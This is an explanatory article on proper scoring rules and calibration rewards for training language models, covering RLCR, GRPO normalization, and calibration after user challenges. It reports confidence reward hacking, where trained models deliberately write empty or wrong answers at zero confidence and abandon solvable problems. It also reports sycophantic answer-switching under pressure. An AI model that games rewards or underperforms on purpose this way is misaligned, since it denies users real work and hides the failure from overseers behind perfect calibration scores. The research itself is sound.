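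The result is easiest to see with the sign reversed, so that scores are rewards. Let G(p) be the expected reward of an honest forecaster who believes p. For the Brier rule, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a bowl-shaped curve that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. A smooth curve is convex if it never goes below any of its tangent lines. Any convex G, with slope G′, gives a proper rule:

reward if right = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

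reward if wrong = G(q) − qG′(q)

The slope of the Brier curve is 2q − 1. Substituting it gives a score of −(1 − q)² if the event happens and −q² if it doesn't, which are the Brier penalties with a minus sign.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, weighting the two rewards by p and 1 − p gives an expected reward of G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). This is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. An honest report, q = p, gives an expected reward of G(p), which is the height of the curve itself. No tangent rises above the curve, so no other report has a higher expected reward, and the rule is proper.

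The converse also has a short proof. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward at each p is the highest value on any of these lines. The maximum of a set of straight lines is convex, so the honest forecaster's expected reward is convex in p.

The cost of misreporting is the gap between the curve and the tangent:

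G(p) − G(q) − (p − q)G′(q)

Misstating a belief p by a small amount lowers the expected score by about half the curvature G″(p) times the squared error, where G(p) is the expected score for stating p honestly. The Brier curve has the same curvature everywhere, so an error of a given size always lowers the expected score by the same amount. The logarithmic curve has curvature 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a belief of 50% and about 101 at 99%. Under the logarithmic rule, stating 99.9% when one believes 99% lowers the expected score by 0.014, almost as much as the 0.016 for stating 59% when one believes 50%. Under the Brier rule, the loss from the first error is a hundredth of the loss from the second. The logarithmic rule is therefore the better choice where the difference between one error in a hundred and one in a thousand matters.

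Gneiting and Raftery also restate a result by Schervish that gives the curvature a practical meaning. If each user relies on an answer only when its confidence exceeds a personal threshold, a model that believes 70% and reports 90% misleads only the users whose thresholds lie between those figures. The harm is slight for a user with a threshold of 71%, for whom the true figure was almost high enough, and larger for one with a threshold of 89%. The expected loss in score from misreporting is the sum of these harms, weighted by the curvature at each user's threshold. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule gives most weight to those near 0 and 1.

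The curvature also determines whether overconfidence or underconfidence is penalised more. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the loss from misreporting the miscalibration penalty and use it to rank reward rules by the direction of error they penalise less. The Brier rule penalises both directions equally. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who believes 80% loses 0.140 on average by saying 95%, but only 0.054 by saying 65%.

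Where G is straight, a forecaster can misreport without worsening the expected score. Savage called such rules only weakly proper in a discussion of practical problems, which Sono (2006) quotes at length in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. Savage also observed that an ideal forecaster would give the same report under every strictly proper rule, even for tiny payments. The choice among these rules matters only because real forecasters are not ideal.

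A proper scoring rule stays proper if we add an amount that does not depend on the report, because this does not change which report is best. The sum of two proper rules is also proper. But dividing by a quantity that depends on the outcomes can make a proper rule improper. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

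### Calibration and discrimination in the Brier score

So far the argument has concerned a single report. Over many answers, the average Brier score depends both on calibration and on how well the confidence reports separate right answers from wrong ones. This second quality is discrimination, which meteorologists call resolution. Murphy published the standard three-part split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the answers by stated confidence and let a be the model's overall accuracy. Then

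Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + a(1 − a)

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the answers. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy, a, weighted the same way. The last term depends only on how often the model is right.

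Take the model from the earlier ECE example, which was right on 75% of its 60 answers at 90% confidence and on 60% of its 40 answers at 60% confidence. Its overall accuracy is 69%. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the terms can be found by comparing the scores of three sets of reports:

| Reports for the same 100 answers | Average Brier score |
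|---|---|
| The model's own: 90% and 60% | 0.2220 |
| Recalibrated: 75% and 60% | 0.2085 |
| Overall accuracy every time: 69% | 0.2139 |

The calibration error is 0.2220 − 0.2085 = 0.0135, which is how much recalibration would lower the score. Discrimination is 0.2139 − 0.2085 = 0.0054, which is how much lower the score is with two well-chosen numbers than with one.

A forecaster who always states the base rate, here 69%, is perfectly calibrated but has zero discrimination, because all the answers fall into one group. In this example, that forecaster still gets a better Brier score than the model, because the model's overconfidence worsens its score more than its discrimination improves it.

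Brier made the same comparison with ten rain forecasts. It rained three times, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, against 0.19 for the actual forecasts. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so these figures are twice those given by the definition used here.) A series of 85 forecasts distinguished wet periods from dry ones to some extent but was poorly calibrated. When the forecasts put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, and Brier recommended adjusting the scale.

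The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that such an adjustment can repair calibration but cannot create discrimination. This limits what recalibration could do for Tran's Qwen2.5-7B, whose stated confidence before the user replied separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. Recalibration would have moved its confidence scores close to the base rate of correct answers and left them almost useless for choosing between answers.

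Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score, not only the Brier score, splits into a calibration part and a discrimination part, and that better-informed forecasts improve the discrimination part. A proper rule therefore rewards a forecaster for using information as well as for being honest about it.

The model that starts at 80% improves its expected Brier score by 0.01 if it updates correctly on whether the ordinary user objects, and by about 0.054 if it updates correctly on whether the expert objects. Changing its confidence at all in response to the indiscriminate objector makes its expected score worse.

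### What the proofs assume

A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, even when the belief is false, so someone who is 90% sure of a falsehood expects the best score from reporting 90%. It is less clear what counts as a language model's belief. Damani and colleagues note that once the model has written its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being right is 1 or 0. A model with limited information or computation can still be uncertain which it is. If it cannot tell a group of questions apart and gets 70% of them right, the best single report for that group is 70%. Training with a proper rule therefore pushes the model's stated confidence towards its accuracy on the training questions, but the proofs do not guarantee that its confidence will match its accuracy on other questions.

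The rule also needs a known outcome to score a prediction against. Savage gave the example of a geologist who advises an oil company on where to drill. If the company doesn't drill because the geologist is pessimistic, nobody finds out whether the pessimism was justified, so the company cannot score the prediction.

The proofs also assume that the forecaster maximizes the expected score. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010) make this explicit in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* by assuming a risk-neutral expert. Suppose an expert values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, and is paid 1 minus the Brier penalty. If this expert believes 70%, the best report is about 65%, because a report closer to 50% makes the payment less variable. When the expert's attitude to money is known, the payment can be adjusted to cancel the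 distortion, in this case by squaring the payment.

Savage saw a dilemma in setting payments, because larger ones make experts think harder but also give them more reason to distort their reports. Attitudes to probability can also distort reports. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that an agent who gives some probabilities more or less weight than they deserve will report those weights instead of its beliefs.

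We need not assume that a language model wants the payment, because training itself pushes the average reward up. But training must get close to the best policy, and nothing else in the reward can depend on the reported confidence. Savage noted that experts want to appear worthy of keeping their jobs, and a reward for pleasing users could distort a model's reports in a similar way.

A proper scoring rule gives a model only a weak incentive to fix small errors in its confidence. An error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. If a calibrated model rounds its confidence to the nearest ten points, the error is at most 0.05, which adds at most 0.0025.

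Chance differences between questions easily hide a penalty this small. If the true chance is 70%, a report of 80% scores 0.05 better than a report of 70% each time the answer is right and 0.15 worse each time it is wrong. The honest report's average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 questions. Multiplying the score by ten does not reduce that number, because it also multiplies the chance differences by ten. The logarithmic rule needs only slightly fewer questions, about 310.

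## How is a scoring rule turned into a training reward, and how can models game it?

A proper scoring rule governs only the stated confidence, but training reinforces anything that raises the reward, including a change to the answer. A rule that is proper for the confidence can therefore still be a bad reward for the model as a whole.

### Why a correctness reward encourages guessing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. Under the correctness reward, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero, and sounding certain doesn't lower the reward.

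Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. After training, nearly all of the model's stated confidences were between 90% and 100%, but only 63% of its answers were right. Its ECE was 0.37, exactly what it would have been had the model stated 100% confidence every time. ECE had been 0.53 before training, and it fell because accuracy rose from 39.7%, not because the model's stated confidence fell. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The researchers asked the model for its confidence only at test time, so the result shows what happens to confidence when training ignores it.

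One remedy is to charge for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed such a scheme in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the model takes a quiz that pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with chance p of being right expects to earn

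p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

by answering, and this is positive exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 and should abstain. With a threshold of zero, errors are free and the quiz becomes the correctness reward. The framework goes by the name of behavioral calibration, and in it the model's confidence shows in its decision to answer or abstain.

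A single threshold teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which has the same incentives as the quiz with a threshold of 50%. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than with the correctness reward. They add that a model may learn to abstain on hard questions, and then it cannot get better at them.

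### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

To get a graded confidence, Damani and colleagues have the model state a number and subtract the Brier penalty from the correctness reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For a stated confidence q, the reward is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if the answer is wrong

At 100% confidence, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns −0.25. At 0%, both earn 0.

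An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so a model that states its true chance of being right expects to earn

p − p(1 − p) = p²

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when q = p. The first term rises with p, so even with the calibration term in the reward, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, honest reporting gives an expected reward of 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.49 for one with a 70% chance.

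RLCR rewards progress on hard questions rather weakly. Going from a 10% to a 20% chance of being right raises the expected reward by 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by 0.17. The correctness reward rises by 0.10 in both cases.

The RLCR reward is also a weighted sum of scores on Kalai's quizzes, with one quiz at every threshold. A model that states 70% confidence is treated as answering every quiz with a threshold below 70% and abstaining from the rest. If the quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a model that states confidence q gets a total score of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that other non-negative weights also give rewards that encourage both honesty and effort, provided the sums are finite.

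### What RLCR training achieved

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two relevant ones so that the model would face some questions it could not reliably answer. For each question the model wrote 32 responses, each containing reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems from a collection called Big-Math. Neither experiment included user replies.

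| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Big-Math | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
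| Big-Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On questions like those in training, RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, its calibration error was roughly half that of correctness training, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by 21 to 25 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. When the researchers sampled many responses to one question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions.

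A separate model can also supply the confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, close to RLCR's results. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The drawback is that this method requires training and running two large models.

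Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Requiring the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing an analysis. The gain varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2 7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with correctness training, while Qwen3-8B had 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with correctness training.

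### Training only the confidence

Another approach trains only the model's stated confidence. In Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues had the model write its answer first, then treated that answer as part of the prompt and applied the logarithmic reward to the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Llama-3-8B fell from 0.35 to 0.02 while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

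Calibration carried over unevenly to other subjects. ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on commonsense questions. Even there, the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Other models ended up less well calibrated than Llama even on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning. Just before a model writes its confidence, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning would sample one of these numbers and score it. ConfTuner computes the Brier penalty for all 101 and averages them, using the model's own probabilities as weights:

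loss = Σ (probability of stating i%) × (outcome − i ÷ 100)²

Ordinary supervised training then lowers this average directly. The expected loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right. Scoring every possible number removes the noise from sampling one, but some noise remains because the answer may happen to be right or wrong.

ConfTuner needed only 2,000 HotpotQA questions and four minutes of training on four GPUs. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Damani and colleagues reached 0.03 with a Qwen2.5-7B model on their version of the same dataset, using far more training, so the model itself probably didn't limit ConfTuner's result. The tuned Llama also estimated confidence in GPT-4o's answers, with an average ECE of 0.10 across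 five datasets, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues started from their correctness-trained model and applied a pure Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62%, and ECE was 0.08, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.03. When they applied the same reward to the whole response, including the answer, accuracy fell to zero.

### Why a deliberate error can pay

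The model in that last experiment had learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which is the best possible policy under a pure Brier reward. A wrong answer at 0% confidence has a penalty of zero, the same as a right answer at 100%. An honest attempt at a question that the model gets right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21. Since few answers are certain to be right, the model can avoid the penalty more reliably by writing one that is certain to be wrong. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

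Under any proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex function of p, the probability of the outcome. For the Brier rule, it is −p(1 − p), which is highest when the outcome is certain, at p = 0 or p = 1. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the chance of rain, a language model can game the rule by lowering its own chance of being right to zero and reporting zero confidence.

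Adding a correctness reward tilts the curve upwards to the right. At the left-hand end the Brier curve slopes down at a rate of 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough to level it there and make it rise everywhere else. That is the RLCR reward. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest model expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

which is negative for any chance below 50%. On those questions a deliberate error at zero confidence, which earns 0, beats an honest attempt. The logarithmic curve is infinitely steep at the left-hand end, so no finite correctness reward can level it. With a correctness reward of 1 and the full logarithmic penalty, a combination that Tan and colleagues call Log-1, the deliberate error is better whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

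| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier only | RLCR | Double Brier penalty (Brier-2) | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. A model that deliberately answers wrong and states zero confidence earns 0 in every column, so wherever an entry is negative, giving up earns more on average than trying.

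Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that a model cannot game in this way:

1. A right answer earns more the higher its stated confidence, and a wrong answer earns less.
2. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.
3. The expected reward for an honest report rises with the chance of being right.

The first condition follows from the other two, but it is easy to check. Once the rule is proper, the third condition requires only that a right answer still earn at least as much as a wrong one as confidence approaches zero. RLCR meets this condition because both earn 0 at zero confidence. Brier-2 fails it because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Damani and colleagues had already derived this test for rewards that add a fixed bonus for correctness, and Tan and colleagues extended it to bonuses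 that depend on the stated confidence.

### How often models find the exploit

An incentive to cheat matters only if the model learns to act on it during training. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward and measured accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard questions. HotpotQA-Modified is their version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, and DeepMath and BigMath are sets of math problems.

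| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-1 | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 27% |
| Brier-2 | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 32% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% | 40% | 31% |

The pure scoring rules destroyed accuracy everywhere. On HotpotQA-Modified, the two mixed rewards that fail the test had a more selective effect. Under Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions but more than half on hard ones, as expected if it gave up mainly where an honest attempt earned little reward. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

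The theory does not predict where this hacking will occur. On hard BigMath problems, the model kept trying even though it was right only about a third of the time, well below the 50% at which Brier-2 starts to favour a deliberate error. The overall difficulty of the dataset may explain this. With the correctness reward, the model got about two thirds of BigMath right, so giving up on everything would have lowered its reward. To gain, it would have had to learn which problems to abandon. On DeepMath, where it got less than half right, giving up on everything gave a higher reward than honest effort, and the model did so under both mixed rewards. Tan and colleagues leave the question of exactly when hacking occurs to later work.

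Damani and colleagues looked for hacking with the logarithmic penalty and found it only in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, or could answer −1 with confidence 0. With the logarithmic penalty, it answered −1 nearly every time, which gave it zero accuracy and an ECE of zero. It made real predictions when trained with the Brier penalty and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty kept an accuracy of 59.5% and showed no sign of this hacking.

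The test questions can explain only part of this contrast. Damani and colleagues tested on questions that still had both relevant paragraphs, and hacking is least visible on easy questions. But Log-1 cut the accuracy of Tan's model to 20% even on easy ones. Tan's model was also smaller (3 billion parameters versus 7 billion), and Damani and colleagues suspect that both model size and the data matter. Their null result is best read as one training run in which the model did not learn the exploit.

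Developers who want the logarithmic rule's sensitivity near 0 and 1 can use it safely by limiting its penalty. Tan and colleagues kept stated confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 and scaled the penalty down to about a fifth, so a right answer at the lowest allowed confidence earned 0, slightly more than a wrong one. Their model was as accurate as one trained with the correctness reward at every level of difficulty.

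Calibration measures do not reveal the problem, because a model that always answers wrongly at zero confidence has a perfect ECE and a perfect Brier score. Evaluators also need to track accuracy, and to do so separately for hard questions, since a gain on easy ones could hide the loss. When the paragraphs needed for an answer are missing, a zero-confidence "Unknown" may serve the user better than a guess with a 20% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues count it as an error but acknowledge that their work does not settle how a model should respond when it lacks the information. On DeepMath, though, the model gave up on problems it could have solved 40 to 50% of the time.

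### Agents that search

RLCR has run into trouble with models that use tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing how two kinds of tool affect confidence, using questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong with and without tools. The model's average confidence in its wrong answers to HotpotQA questions rose from 86% to 97% after it was trained to use a search engine. Its confidence in wrong answers to competition mathematics fell from 97% to about 87% after it was trained to run code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats getting results as support for its answer.

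They then trained three search agents with several rewards. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries used in training, and SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions not used in training.

| Reward | Accuracy, Natural Questions | ECE | Accuracy, SimpleQA-verified | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 34.8% | 0.61 |
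| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 | 21.2% | 0.03 |
| Correctness minus a third of the Brier penalty | 44.5% | 0.31 | 35.8% | 0.20 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.30 | 36.6% | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered accuracy in eight of the nine pairings of three models with three datasets. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, although RLCR passes Tan's test and an honest attempt is the best policy under it.

The tie at zero confidence may reconcile the two. If a model states a confidence of 0, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so the reward gives it no incentive to be accurate. In general, a small gain in accuracy is worth 2q times as much as under the correctness reward, where q is the stated confidence, so a model that has drifted towards low confidence has little incentive to recover. The scores of the RLCR-trained Qwen2.5-3B fit this account. Its Brier score equals its ECE on all three datasets,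 as would happen if it stated only 0% or 100%. On this reading, the model did not earn more by becoming less accurate, but got stuck where greater accuracy earned no extra reward.

The margin-separated reward removes the tie. A right answer earns at least 1 whatever its confidence, and a wrong answer at most 0:

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is right

−β₂q² if the answer is wrong

This reward is proper only when the two weights are equal, which makes it a correctness reward with a smaller Brier penalty. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model that believes its answer has a 50% chance of being correct would maximize its expected reward by stating 67%. In the experiments, training with the margin kept accuracy at or near the level of correctness training and, in most cases, reduced ECE by a third to two thirds. Calibration was still far from good. On Natural Questions, the stated confidence of agents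 that were right 45% of the time differed from their true accuracy by about 30 points.

### Normalization in GRPO

A proper reward can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm alters it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can undo the scoring rule's incentive for calibration.

Suppose a model has to forecast an event with a 70% chance, and a group contains two responses, one stating 70% and the other 80%. If the event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.04, so the 80% forecast does better by 0.05. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.64, so the 80% forecast does worse by 0.15. The honest forecast scores better on average because the larger loss outweighs the more frequent gain. But after division by the standard deviation, the better response always receives +1 and the worse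 one −1. The 80% forecast then averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the honest one −0.4. Once the model has moved to 80%, a 90% forecast earns more reward for the same reason. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the extra penalty for confident errors, which leaves the same incentive as the linear rule, under which anyone who is more than 50% sure should claim certainty.

Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event, using the logarithmic reward. With standard GRPO, the model ended up giving the highest available probability to every event that was more likely than not, and the lowest to all others. Without the division by the standard deviation, its ECE was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict from real experiments whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Two other reinforcement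 learning algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation also gave 0.04. Accuracy was about the same in all cases, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

The direction of the distortion depends on the forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events with several possible outcomes, proves that the division leaves the best report unchanged only if rewards are equally spread out under every outcome. Otherwise, the division may sharpen the forecast, flatten it, or shift probability from one outcome to another.

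These analyses cover events whose outcome is the same for every response in the group. When a model answers questions, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, which makes the effect harder to predict. If all the responses give the same answer, the situation matches the example. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left the division out, so it cannot explain their results. Xuan and colleagues also used GRPO, and if their setup included the division, it could have contributed to the all-or-nothing confidence of their RLCR agents.

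### Leanings under valid rewards

Rewards that meet all three of Tan's conditions still differ in which mistakes they penalize more, and this affects the direction of an imperfectly trained model's errors.

Tan and colleagues built a range of such rewards, with RLCR in the middle. At one end is the correctness reward, which doesn't penalize overconfidence. At the other is a hybrid that, for a stated confidence q, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The hybrid is another sum of Kalai's quizzes, this time with equal weight on every threshold. For a model that is right 70% of the time, stating 90% under the hybrid lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. Under RLCR, either misstatement lowers it by 0.04.

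Tan and colleagues subtracted average confidence from accuracy and found that, as predicted, overconfidence generally shrank as the reward moved from the correctness end of the range towards the hybrid. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses broke the required format, which lowered the measured accuracy.

A developer who considers overconfidence the more harmful mistake could therefore choose a reward near the cautious end, but in one case this lowered accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B trained with the hybrid solved 33% of easy problems and 29% of hard ones, compared with 53% and 42% with the correctness reward. The hybrid gives no incentive to answer wrongly. Like RLCR, however, it gives the same reward for right and wrong answers at zero confidence, so a hesitant model has little incentive to improve.

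## Does calibration learned on single questions survive a user's challenge?

Scoring only a model's first answers does not constrain what it says after an objection. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions where it states 80% confidence. When the ordinary user from the earlier example objects, only 67% of the disputed answers are right, so a model that still states 80% confidence is overconfident by 13 points. When the expert objects, only 36% are right, and the same model is overconfident by 44 points.

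Calibration can also fail when the objection carries no information. If a user challenges every answer, right or wrong, a model that repeats its answer and its confidence stays as well calibrated as before. It becomes miscalibrated if, for example, it swaps right answers for wrong ones and still states 80% confidence. Most experiments challenge answers indiscriminately, so any rise in calibration error comes from the model's reaction to the challenge.

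A model can also be well calibrated on single questions and still be sycophantic. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) used GRPO to reward a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Despite the paper's title, the model's expected calibration error on separate MMLU questions rose by only 0.006, too little to distinguish from chance.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve training a model with a reward such as RLCR, challenging its answers, and then comparing its confidence with its accuracy. Damani and colleagues tested RLCR without user replies, and even then the model's calibration weakened on unfamiliar datasets. The available evidence comes from models trained without such a reward, from calibrators fitted to their outputs, and from one small model trained to update consistently.

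### Calibration error after persuasion

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration separately at each turn of a conversation. Its ECE@T metric is the ECE computed only on answers at turn T, while ECE@D pools the answers from all turns. Pooling can hide errors. Suppose answers at 70% confidence are right 80% of the time at the first turn and 60% at the second. If both turns have the same number of answers, the pooled error is zero, although confidence is ten points off at each turn.

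The researchers put factual questions to three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They replied to the answers with messages drawn at random from a set of eight, which included "Are you certain about that?", an appeal to what most people think, an insult, and a suggested alternative answer. None of the messages contained evidence. Each conversation ended when the model changed its answer or at the fifth turn.

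The table gives the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B before and after the first challenge. DCal and MTCal are calibrators that the researchers trained.

| Confidence measure | TriviaQA, turn 1 | Turn 2 | SciQ, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Natural Questions, turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
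| DCal | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MTCal | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The calibration error of sequence likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, rose by 10 to 20 points as the model became overconfident. It changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and it was often more confident in the new answer. In 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Across all the existing confidence measures in the study, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 10 points for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B but only 3 for Gemma-2-9B.

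Stated confidence also became less calibrated. Its ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, whereas Tran found that it fell in the same model when the user objected and named a wrong answer. The mix of challenges may explain the difference. Most of the eight messages name no alternative answer, and in Tran's experiment the model lost more than twice as many right answers when the user only objected as when the user also named a wrong answer.

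The size of these effects may also depend on the reply format. The instructions limited every reply to a phrase of one to four words, which left the models no room to recheck their answers. Lee's results suggest that longer replies would have let at least some models correct more of their errors.

Models' confidence can be poorly calibrated in later turns even when nobody disagrees with them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, had models guess a hidden city from clues that arrived one at a time. Llama-3.1-70B was right 19% of the time, and its stated confidence was about 66 points off on average. When the researchers gave the clues in a single summary, accuracy was similar, but the confidence measures behaved very differently. A model's confidence can therefore depend on whether the same information arrives over several turns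 or all at once.

### Calibrators for later turns

MTCal is a small neural network that reads a model's internal activations and outputs a confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues sorted the answers at each turn into bins by sequence likelihood, calculated each bin's accuracy, and trained the network to predict that accuracy by minimizing squared error. On TriviaQA, MTCal's expected calibration error fell from 5.0% at the first turn to 2.3% at the second, while DCal's rose from 6.6% to 21.3%.

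DCal's calibration failed on later answers even though its training included them. Unlike MTCal, it was trained to reduce the pooled error, ECE@D, rather than the error at each turn. Its pooled error on TriviaQA was only 0.08, presumably because errors at different turns partly cancelled out. The comparison shows that adding challenged answers to the training data is not enough if the training target pools all turns.

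Another comparison comes closer to testing single-question calibration because it gave some calibrators only the original question and the model's current answer. The ECE of Llama's sequence likelihood was then 0.08 at the first and second turns and stayed below 0.10 through the fifth. With the rest of the conversation included, it rose to 0.26 at the second turn. Apricot, a separate small language model trained to predict accuracy from the question and answer, had an ECE between 0.05 and 0.07 at all five turns.

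So single-question calibration can survive a challenge if the calibrator's input excludes the challenge. Excluding it does little harm when the objections are uninformative, as they were here. But in the earlier example with the expert, an estimate that ignored the objection would be 44 points too high.

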